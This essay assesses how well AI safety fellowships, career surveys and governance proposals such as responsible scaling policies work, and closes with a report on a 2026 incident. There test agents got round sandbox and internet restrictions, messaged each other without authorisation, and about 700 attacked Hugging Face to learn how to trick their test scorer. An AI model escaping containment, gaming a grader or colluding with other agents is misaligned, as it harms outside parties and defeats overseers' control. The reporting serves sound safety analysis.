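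Within a few months, an organiser can see whether fellows finish anything. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. Publication is a more demanding measure than a rating because strangers can criticise a published paper. But Anthropic supplies the mentors, and a publication doesn't show how much the fellow contributed. Published work can also be less formal than a paper. MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for about twelve weeks, surveyed its alumni in 2024 and found that 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as posts on the forum LessWrong.

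Career changes take longer. Bergal, whose team at Coefficient Giving funds many of these programmes, says that people often go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year, and that even some university students do. This is her impression from the cases she has seen, and some people take longer. In 2015, someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the risks from AI, in his first week at university. He began doing safety research in 2022, so whoever gave him the book would have waited seven years for any sign that it had mattered. He took part in MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which later tested Sonnet 4.5.

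Programmes that take people later in their careers get feedback sooner. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says that its most valuable results, such as new research organisations and influential papers, typically appear 6 to 18 months after a fellow leaves. He gave this figure in a discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit by an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety.

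Eighteen months is far longer than the half hour in which an AI agent can test a new training method. But it is shorter than the two and a half years that passed before anyone identified the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate, or the nine years between MIRI's research agenda and its decision to put communication first. An organiser who trains junior researchers therefore waits longer for feedback than most experimenters, but not as long as many people who work by argument and proof.

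### A coding test that predicted admission

Organisers can learn from their records before participants' careers have developed. MATS used to give applicants a coding test, and it asks mentors to rate the fellows they supervise. An unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026) found that test scores predicted who got in. A randomly chosen successful applicant had outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. Among those who got in, however, test scores had roughly zero correlation with mentors' ratings. The result held in three cohorts, and the analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

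MATS had mostly admitted people with good scores on the programming test, so the scores varied too little to show whether they predicted mentors' ratings. The test may still be useful for screening out people who can't program. Hogarth's personnel manager has the same problem, because he never finds out how the people he rejects would have performed. The ratings are also an imprecise measure. Mentors scored several separate qualities, but a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation, which suggests that mentors who liked a fellow gave them higher scores on everything. All the application data together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort.

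Even so, an organiser found evidence within a few cohorts that one of her selection tools wasn't working as she thought. Kahneman's army interviews had the same fault, which was also discovered from the training school's figures. The mentors' ratings don't measure whether good fellows go on to do good work. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior researchers, then revised his ratings after seeing how they had turned out. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. He had first rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average".

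### Asking people what influenced them

Coefficient Giving has tried to learn what leads people into valuable work by asking those already doing it. In 2020 and 2023, Bergal's team asked a few hundred people what had shaped their careers. The respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and movement-building organisations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. In one open-ended question, the team asked them to name the four most important influences.

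Of the 329 people who answered in 2023, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours' careers advice (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky (11%), who was named more often than any other author. The 60% is striking because respondents could also have named a partner or simple curiosity, and some did. We wouldn't expect so many people to trace their career choices to a short list of organisations if those choices were mostly accidents.

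Bergal acknowledges several biases in the data. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the movement-building organisations it wanted to assess. Respondents who knew that Coefficient Giving was asking may have thought first of things it had funded. The answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. Her team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data.

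The survey only reached people who had already entered the field or looked likely to, so even a perfectly representative sample of them couldn't show how many others went through the same programmes and left. Suppose one retreat brings 20 of its 100 guests into AI safety, and another brings in 20 of its 2,000. Both would get the same number of mentions in the survey, although the first was twenty times as likely to change a guest's career. The survey would also miss anyone whom a clumsy student group had put off.

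The ranking also favors sources that have been around longer. Six respondents in 2023 named MATS, which had begun in the winter of 2021–22, and fourteen named the writings of the philosopher Peter Singer, who had been publishing for half a century. MATS still had few alumni, so six may have been a large share of them. A funder who counted mentions would have put MATS far down the list, though by 2026 it had trained more than 440 people.

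The survey is more informative about outreach than about courses in one respect. A writer can count readers within hours, but the count gives almost no indication of who will change careers because of an article. Bergal thinks the effects of writing and video are very unequal, so that a few authors have had enormous influence and most should expect little reach. She thinks programmes and events can do a good deal without being exceptional. If so, the organiser of an ordinary retreat gets more usable feedback than a writer, because most retreats produce some visible result, while a writer can't tell a bad essay from one that hasn't yet reached the right reader.

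### Where the alumni work

Following everyone who took part in a programme avoids asking only those who stayed. In the 2024 survey, MATS heard from 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of its first four rounds. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control (keeping an AI from doing harm even if it is misaligned) and 29% were doing alignment research independently, which adds up to the 78% that MATS reported.

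More than half of the alumni didn't reply, so the true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of them had stayed in the field, to 90%, if all of them had. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each person had gone, since this is usually public. It has since reported that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. The groups aren't identical, but the newer figure makes it unlikely that most of those who didn't reply had left the field.

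Some alumni go to work on making AI more capable, which could increase the risk, but the figures for this group are less reliable. In the 2024 survey it was 1.4%, or one person out of 72, though MATS first printed 7% by mistake. Someone from MATS has since written that its longer-run career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in a capabilities job. That is a much larger share in capabilities than in the survey, though the later data also cover more rounds. The line between the two categories is also unclear. MATS listed how three alumni who had ticked "capabilities" described their jobs, and one description began "Alignment and pretraining".

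A further MATS alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents. According to an unsigned analysis of the survey, successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the results are an upper bound. Even as an upper bound, they need care because 94% of respondents in one cohort reportedly worked for AI safety organisations and 100% for leading AI companies. Either the categories overlap or the answers were miscoded. The analysis also concludes that alumni credited connections and credentials more than skills, but improved research or technical skill is at the top of its own list.

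### Who would have come anyway

If a high share of a programme's alumni work in AI safety, the programme may have changed their careers, or it may have selected people who were already heading into the field. Thomas-Walters reports that Jamie Bernardi, who ran a large introductory course, made this point about his own students in 2024. They took the course because the topic interested them, so he couldn't know which of their later steps it had caused.

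In a MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. A funder would draw quite different conclusions if all of them had said "probably" than if all of them had said "possibly". Some respondents reported a smaller effect, with 10% saying that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% by between one and six months. People are also poor judges of what they would have done without a programme, particularly when it has helped them.

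In the same survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without pay. The stipend was $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023. Thomas-Walters regards this answer as possibly the most significant finding in the report, because people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. These alumni do seem to have been motivated, but they may still have needed the mentor, the office or the other fellows, and someone who would take part without pay presumably values these highly. Their answer is better evidence that MATS could have paid some of them less than that they didn't need the program.

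Her audit covered 17 training and fellowship programmes. She used AI to search for their published results and checked each figure against the live page. None of the 17 had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, or said before a cohort began how it would measure success. Two had given the response rate of the survey behind their main claims, and one had given its full cost per outcome. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, stated that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role.

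AI Safety Camp, which has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had done the most to open itself to criticism, by commissioning an outside assessment and publishing it in full, including the least flattering estimate. Thomas-Walters thought the programmes with the most money tended to disclose the fewest details. Kidd replied that the camp had probably commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes had less reason to. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. If so, the funder may know much more than outsiders do, but other programmes can't learn from its findings and nobody else can check them.

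Thomas-Walters points out that even an organiser who knew which of her fellows would have entered the field anyway would also need to know whether their employers could have hired someone equally good. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni, 80 of whom work in AI safety. If half of those 80 would have entered the field regardless, and employers had an equally good candidate for 60% of the other 40 jobs, the programme has added 16 people's worth of work. If both shares are 20%, it has added about 51. The programme would put the same 80% figure on its website in both cases, so nobody could use that figure to tell them apart.

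The second share may be rising. One estimate in the audit is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, while the field is shortest of experienced mentors, managers and grantmakers. An organiser could learn about this fairly easily by asking hiring managers, when they appoint one of her alumni, who else was on the final list. 80,000 Hours came close to this when it reported 15 cases in which organisations hired people they "weren't otherwise exploring". A programme can still be useful when its alumni take jobs that others would have filled. As a reader of the audit pointed out, a selective fellowship also saves employers the work of finding and assessing people.

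### Several programmes, one career

In Shah's example, five organisations each paid $1,000 for the same $2,000 worth of good from Alice, and each correctly measured its own counterfactual impact. A funder who added up the five reports would believe he had bought $10,000 worth of good.

Hobbhahn's career looks a lot like Alice's. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. He has also described the personal grants he received before MATS as very important, because they removed his excuses about money and a stable career. Friends in the Bay Area and his mentor at MATS encouraged him to start the organisation, and philanthropists supplied its first funds. Each of these might have been necessary, but if the grantmaker, the mentor, the donors and MATS each claim full credit for Apollo, it is counted four times.

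Christopher Clay compiled the careers of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Among alumni of the Talos Network, which works on AI policy, the share was 32.3%. If all nine programmes publish how many alumni they have placed, adding the numbers together will count many people twice. Clay called the counterfactual the "Golden Egg" of his project and asked for help with it.

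The Coefficient Giving survey can also count the same career several times, because each respondent could name four influences. One way to avoid double counting is to divide each career equally among the influences the person names, so that four programmes get a quarter each. The total is then correct, but the shares are a convention. If Alice would have done nothing without all five of her benefactors, withdrawing a fifth of the money would lose all of the good. A funder deciding whether to close one programme needs to know what would happen without it, which the shares don't show.

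### Comparing people on either side of the line

The audit proposes estimating the counterfactual without relying on alumni's opinions. Most of these programmes reject far more people than they accept, and they score applicants and keep their contact details. Applicants who just missed a place probably resemble those who just got one. A study could compare how many people in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. This is a regression discontinuity design if it uses a fixed cut-off on a numerical score, and researchers have applied it to early-career grants and to a programme for new companies.

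Thomas-Walters found no such study of an AI safety programme. The nearest work she knew of was Fodor and Tidmarsh's 2024 survey of people who attended effective altruism conferences. They compared changes in attendees over time with changes in a group of non-attendees, which removes differences that were there from the start. It doesn't rule out that people attend a conference when they are about to become more involved anyway. The conferences had an admissions process, so Fodor and Tidmarsh could have drawn a comparison group from applicants who were turned away.

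About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026. The programme used AI to score their materials, and about 600 went on to a final stage in which mentors ranked applicants for their own projects. MATS made about 120 offers. Crossing the cut-off for the final stage barely changed an applicant's chance of a place, because the analysis of selection at MATS shows that mentors almost never ranked applicants who were only just above it. The cut-off is therefore of little use to a study, even though it is a sharp one on a numerical score, as the statistical method requires. A study would have to use each mentor's separate list, and compare the last people the mentor accepted with the first ones on the waiting list, which had about 63 names in all.

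That is a small group. We can calculate how many people a simple randomised trial would need using the usual conventions (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect).

| Outcome | Without the programme | With it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in AI safety | 60% | 80% | about 80 |
| Works in AI safety | 70% | 80% | about 290 |
| Has co-founded an organisation | 5% | 10% | about 430 |

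The percentages are invented, apart from the 80% and 10% that MATS reports for its alumni. With one waiting list, MATS could detect only a very large effect on whether people enter the field. It would need many rounds to detect a doubling in the number of founders, although new organisations are among the results that Kidd values most. Comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off score takes more people than a randomised trial, because the effect of the programme has to be separated from the effect of the score. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling several programmes, although this would not show which of them works.

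MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the 2,200 applicants had applied before, so some rejected applicants in a comparison group would get in later. Others would go to a different fellowship. The study would then measure what a place at MATS adds beyond a person's next best option. This would help a funder decide whether to enlarge MATS, but it would be much less useful for judging whether the field needs fellowships at all, because many people in the comparison group would have attended other fellowships.

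Kidd has said that many rejected applicants are very proficient and can't find anything better to do, and that some already have safety research experience. This claim is unusually well suited to testing. If he is right, accepted and rejected applicants should be well matched, and the programme should make a visible difference to those who get in.

Kidd was nevertheless reluctant to randomise admission when a reader with a background in global health suggested it. He thinks there may be only a few years until AI matches human abilities, so every cohort counts. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best of them would not accept a lottery. The results would also take a long time to arrive. Thomas-Walters answered that a study of past applicants needs no lottery and makes no cohort worse. This answers every objection except the delay, and a programme that has been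 running since 2021 already has applicants for whom 18 months have passed. Privacy law is a more practical obstacle, since people gave their details to apply to the programme, not to take part in a study.

Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs short training courses, raised a harder objection. In his experience, the best three people in a class of fifteen often have more impact than the other twelve combined, and comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth doesn't measure the course's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help, so a programme may make the most difference to applicants near the admission cutoff. Both could be right about some programmes, but neither had data. A lottery that included the very best applicants could settle the question, but nobody wants to run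 one.

ML4Good responded to the audit within days by publishing its own impact assessment, including its response rate and full cost per outcome. It also said it would try to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort.

### Counting research years

A funder who knows how many people a programme has added must still decide how much they are worth. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has built a cost-effectiveness model that uses quality-adjusted research years, a unit similar to the quality-adjusted life years used by health economists. A year of work by a researcher of standard ability on a standard problem counts as one, and other people's years count for more or less.

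A simplified version with invented figures shows how such a model works. A programme costs $1 million and trains 50 people, of whom 10 enter the field who would not have done so otherwise. Each works for five years, which makes 50 years of research. They are beginners, so each year counts as half a year by an experienced researcher. The programme has then produced

10 × 5 × 0.5 = 25 quality-adjusted research years,

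at $40,000 each. Hiring an experienced researcher for a year costs $200,000 and produces one. On these figures the programme is five times as cost-effective as direct research, and nobody has had to say how much a year of research lowers the risk from AI, because both sides of the comparison are in the same unit. This is the multiplier argument again, in dollars.

| Case | Quality-adjusted years | Cost of each |
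|---|---|---|
| The programme as described | 25 | $40,000 |
| Only 2 of the 10 would not have come anyway | 5 | $200,000 |
| The recruits' line of research is a tenth as useful | 2.5 | $400,000 |
| The programme also pays its recruits $100,000 a year | 25 | $240,000 |
| Hiring an experienced researcher | 1 | $200,000 |

An organiser can count how many fellows enter the field, track how long they stay, and estimate from rejected applicants how many would have entered anyway. The fellows' ability relative to an experienced researcher is harder to measure, but employers and mentors have some idea of it. The weight for the usefulness of a line of research is a judgement. Someone has to decide that a year spent on interpretability is worth, say, twice as much as a year spent on debate, based on whatever evidence there is that either will prevent a catastrophe. The weight wouldn't matter if everyone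 worked on the same thing, but when recruits do different work from the researcher they are compared with, changing it can reverse the answer, as the third row shows.

For the fourth row, whether to count recruits' salaries as a cost of the programme depends on whether money or good researchers are scarcer. If funders have more money than good people to spend it on, the salaries use little money that they would otherwise have spent well. If good researchers are already failing to find jobs, the salaries should be counted in full, and on these figures the programme is then slightly worse than hiring the experienced researcher directly.

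### People who have watched both

Bergal is one of the few people who have judged research grants and movement-building grants side by side. When she joined Coefficient Giving in 2021, she split her time between technical safety research and movement building. She later moved to movement building full-time, partly because she thought it was several times as valuable, perhaps ten times. She thinks the opportunities in technical research have improved a lot since then, and she says she has no rigorous way to compare the two. Her view deserves some weight because she saw what both sets of grants produced, but she relied on the kinds of evidence described above and has since spent years working on movement building.

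Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave Bergal a more cautious assessment. He described MATS and Redwood as two different ideas for getting more technical safety research done. He thought it very unclear which had worked better, but MATS looked "at the very least competitive" to him. He added that a rule of thumb that would have discouraged people from working on MATS in its early days had turned out badly. Redwood does the kind of work that movement building supposedly distracts people from, so he had less reason than Bergal to be generous to MATS. But his assessment isn't fully independent, because Redwood takes on MATS fellows and Bergal chose whom to quote.

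Both of them compared programmes by the research each one produced. A commenter on Bergal's case for movement building rejected that measure. He thinks most current alignment work is useless, as most work in any field is, and that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand what is happening with AI and what might be done about it. In his view, counting research years leaves out most of what matters. For example, a fellowship whose alumni went on to advise legislators would score close to zero, even if one of them had changed a law.

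## Policy histories as evidence about governance research

An alumna who advises legislators may help change a law and still not know whether it makes anyone safer, and governance researchers have the same problem. There are four signals that a proposal might be working: someone with power takes it up, it becomes binding, the people it covers obey it, and the risk of catastrophe falls.

The first signal can come within months. Nobody has observed the last one for any proposal discussed here, so researchers have to treat the other three as proxies. An example with invented numbers shows how little the first one settles. Suppose a proposal has a 50% chance of passing each step once it has passed the one before. At the outset, its chance of lowering the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. When a company or a legislator takes it up, the chance doubles to 12.5%, but the proposal will still fail seven times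 out of eight. (Some proposals can skip a step, because a company may obey a policy that no law requires.)

### A promise to pause

Responsible scaling policies have gone through enough of these steps to be worth following in full. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, worked on the proposal in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that a company would say in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to handle with its current safeguards. It would test for those abilities and pause if they appeared before better safeguards were ready. For example, a company whose model could help someone build a biological weapon would have to prevent that use before releasing the model. If it couldn't protect the model from theft, it would also have to stop developing similar models.

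METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would stop if the tests found danger and continue if they didn't. METR noted that this depended on the tests being accurate enough.

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its explanation. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fall behind. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic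 had one by early 2026.

The promise had exceptions from the beginning. METR suggested that a careful company might continue if its competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception for an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, widened this to cover any case where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

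In May 2025, twenty months after adopting its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards it had promised for more capable models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse for such weapons without something very much like the policy. He had joined Anthropic by then and worked on the policy, so he is well informed but not independent. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

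On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy and dropped the pause. It had previously started from demanding safeguards, which it could relax if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from modest safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards already in place. It also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models.

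### What people had predicted

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind these policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) that a very good policy, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. His main concern was whether companies would adopt good policies and follow them. He also expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would otherwise have had significant reservations.

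Karnofsky hoped for wide agreement that pausing would be right under certain conditions, and he thought this agreement would make regulation easier. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos (posting as simeon_c, 2023) expected the framework to do harm by default. He argued that it left out basic parts of risk management and let companies oversell what they were doing. He wanted to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" so that nobody would mistake them for anything firmer.

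Campos was right about the misunderstanding. A commenter under Karnofsky's 2026 post says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer give any weight to such promises from AI companies.

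Campos's larger prediction, that the policies would do more harm than good, is much harder to score because we would have to know what safeguards Anthropic and the other companies would have built without them. Christiano's tenfold reduction is also untested, because it assumed very good policies that companies carried out in full.

### Why the tests didn't settle it

In its explanation of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) blames part of the trouble on ambiguous tests. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results remained ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. This differs from the earlier comparison of fast and slow proxies, where the slow one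 did better after a year because the thing being measured stayed the same.

The pause also gave the company a reason to want its models to fall below the higher thresholds. If it declared that a model had crossed one, it would have to stop or slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. METR wanted test results to have serious consequences, but those consequences made the results harder to trust, which is a form of Goodhart's law.

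Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade governments to act. This is a real finding about the original research, and it took between twenty months and two and a half years to emerge. It came from people inside a company trying to apply the policy. A reviewer in 2023 could have doubted that the tests would be clear enough, and METR warned that they might not be, but nobody could have known how wide the ambiguous zone would be.

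Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead. This argument did not depend on such a discovery. METR had discussed the danger in 2023, and *Coordinated Pausing* had proposed that developers agree to pause together when one of them finds a dangerous model. So researchers had identified the problem by argument before any company faced it, but they had no way to make the companies coordinate.

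### What the reversal leaves open

The reversal doesn't show whether a pause would have lowered the risk, because Anthropic removed the promise before it had led to one. However, companies did pause some of their work later in 2026 after incidents. The reversal also doesn't show that the risk rose. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and a promise that a company would break when it mattered offers little protection. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release dangerous models, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks. But they would rather have an honest policy than one the company wouldn't follow.

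People also disagree about what the policy was for. Karnofsky says its core goals were to make companies build safeguards faster, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never one of them. In the discussion of his post, a critic pointed to an earlier report in which Karnofsky had described commitments to "delay AI deployment and/or development" if safeguards weren't ready. Others replied that his position had not changed, because the same report allowed for exceptions.

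The policy failed if its goal was a pause, but it partly succeeded if its goal was to speed up safeguards. An organiser who hasn't decided what her fellowship is for has the same difficulty judging whether it worked.

The commenter who had heard from Anthropic employees that the policy was binding concluded that conditional commitments were no longer viable and that the field should campaign for direct limits on AI development. He guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into conditional plans, though others thought he was overstating it. One person who had disagreed with him conceded that his view had "aged better". Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. He agreed that governments had shown less will to slow AI down than he had hoped, but thought this counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. Two and a half years of experience had convinced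 both of them that the original plan was in trouble, but had not settled what to do instead.

### Audits that start in 2028

Other parts of the policies have become law. California (September 2025) and New York (December 2025) passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic traces these laws partly to the companies' voluntary policies, as do Williams and Freund. Without the policies, legislators might have passed similar laws, or the stricter ones that some early critics wanted.

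Karnofsky has noticed that it is much easier for regulators to require what companies already do. He doesn't think any government has come close to requiring a pause or particular ambitious safeguards. A researcher who counts the laws that contain her ideas may therefore be counting the ideas that require the least change from companies.

Illinois went further than the other two states. Its Senate Bill 315 passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The law requires developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with very large amounts of computing power to hire independent auditors every year. New York's law, the RAISE Act, requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate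 risks* (2026).

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports an objection from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's House sponsor answered that lawmakers had looked into it and found firms that could do the work.

While considering the bill, lawmakers also moved its main effective date from 2027 to 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) lists only two duties that start on 1 January 2027: annual disclosures about who owns and runs the company, and a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The audits, safety frameworks and incident reports start a year later. As of October 2026, none of these duties has begun, and no one can see whether companies will obey the audit requirement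 for at least another fifteen months. Legislators could also amend the act before then. METR listed third-party audits among the rules it hoped for in September 2023, more than four years before the first of these audits can fall due.

When the audits arrive, they will show whether each company follows its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass every year, so the audits are likely to be a fairly good proxy for compliance but a poor one for risk.

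The incident reports may come closer to measuring risk. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that the incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers will have to report these incidents within 72 hours. But if the number of reports rises, officials won't know from the count alone whether models have become more dangerous or companies have become better at noticing incidents.

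Some signals came before the law took effect. On the day the House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit the laws of all three states, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). This shows that OpenAI was preparing to comply, although it had supported the bill and probably had less to change than an opponent would.

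| Signal | Pausing when safeguards lag | Stricter safeguards for more capable models | Annual independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken up | September 2023, by Anthropic | September 2023, by Anthropic | 2026, in the Illinois bill |
| Binding in law | Never | No specific safeguards required, in Karnofsky's account | Signed July 2026, in force from January 2028 |
| Obeyed | Untested when Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 | May 2025, by Anthropic | 2028 at the earliest |
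| Risk fell | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Research as preparation

Governance research may be valuable even if most of its proposals fail. Allan Dafoe, who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *AI Governance* (2020) that the main benefit of such research is to prepare people for decisions that nobody can yet foresee. He contrasted two ways of valuing research. On the "product model", funders pay for written answers to specific questions. On the "field building model", they also pay for the work's effects on the people involved, who become more competent, gain authority, meet others with useful knowledge, and train junior researchers. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from these other benefits.

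Dafoe's example was the control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate an arms race. But the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details that no one could have planned for decades earlier, such as Soviet and American bargaining, espionage, and the personalities of a few officials. The most serious plan needed technically brilliant people like Robert Oppenheimer, and it suffered because Bernard Baruch advocated it poorly. Dafoe concluded that a detailed plan for controlling AI, written many years in advance, is almost certain to fail, but that the people who try to write one will be better prepared when the time comes.

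If he is right, much of governance research is movement building. A research institute that trains junior staff and introduces them to officials is doing what a fellowship does, and has to judge itself by similar evidence, including the career surveys that organisers use. If the 80% figure is accurate, even perfect reviews of its papers would directly assess only a fifth of what the funder is paying for. Those reviews are the feedback that a fellowship lacks, so the objection would not show that governance research as a whole gets better feedback than movement building.

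The 80% is one person's estimate, though, and he ran an organisation of the kind he was describing. He made it when the field was small and new experts were probably worth more than they are now. It covers AI governance, and he gave no such figure for technical research. He also thought researchers should still concentrate on producing good written work, because that is how they become competent and earn authority. A paper can therefore serve as a proxy for its author's ability as well as a product. The proxy is imperfect, since the nuclear case suggests that someone who writes well about treaties may be a poor negotiator.

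The history of the pause fits Dafoe's account in some ways. The original plan failed, but Karnofsky had spent years on it and was able to lead the rewrite. METR had also predicted that people with experience of running these policies would become valuable to regulators. But almost any failed proposal can be defended like this, because somebody always learns something from it. To test the claim, a research group would have to say beforehand what its staff should be able to do in three years. It could, for example, count how often officials ask for their advice or check whether their forecasts about legislation have improved.

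### Checking a published forecast

Defenders of research can reply that anyone can later check whether a governance paper's claims were wrong. METR's 2023 explanation is a fair test of this. METR wrote that it was realistic to hope that "a few months from now" more than one developer would have adopted a reasonably strong policy.

METR's forecast was right about timing and numbers, since OpenAI's framework appeared less than three months later. It was fairly easy to meet, because Anthropic had already adopted a policy and only one more company was needed. METR didn't define "reasonably strong", so a critic who thought both policies were weak could say the forecast had failed. Even if both policies counted as reasonably strong, their publication showed only that companies were willing to publish such policies. It remained unclear for at least another two years whether the companies' tests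 would work and whether they would keep their promises when doing so became expensive.

A more recent prediction is even harder to score because it's unclear what kind of regulation it meant. In the discussion of version 3.0, one defender of the original policy wrote that its strategy had depended on such policies turning into regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely to happen". He was wrong if he meant any binding rule based on these policies, since California already had one and Illinois required annual audits less than five months later, but he has been right so far if he meant a law that would force companies to pause.

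Publication helped most when METR had been specific. Because METR had written down when a company might invoke an exception, Karnofsky could quote the passage in 2026 and say what he would change. METR had overestimated how much the world would learn about the risks from tests, or how willing governments would be to assume that AI was dangerous until proven safe. An organiser can't be corrected in this way if she keeps her theory of who will make a good researcher in her head, but she could write it down before each cohort begins. MATS found the weakness in its coding test because it had kept the applicants' scores.

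## What failures and side effects in the world reveal

Writing a theory down helps only if something later happens that could contradict it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had planted this behaviour for an investigator to find, and the agents harmed a real company, so the breach is closer to ground truth than a benchmark score or a new law. But it was far from a catastrophe, and people still disagree about what it implies about catastrophes.

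### Three assumptions that failed

OpenAI was running a hard test of hacking ability and wanted each agent to work alone, without the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents got around both restrictions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, reconstructed what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had an impossible task and wanted to trick the test's automatic scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

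OpenAI had tested the barriers around the agents before relying on them, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI had also expected the agents to work separately, but once they shared their discoveries, they achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. Testing agents one at a time would have missed this danger, however often OpenAI repeated the test.

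OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the behaviour it wanted to prevent. Researchers reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that it had reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems, which became more common during the run. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI thinks this began when it trained agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and they carried the habit over to tasks they should have done alone. Agents often noted in their reasoning that attacking another company was unethical or outside the task. Some withdrew, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in.

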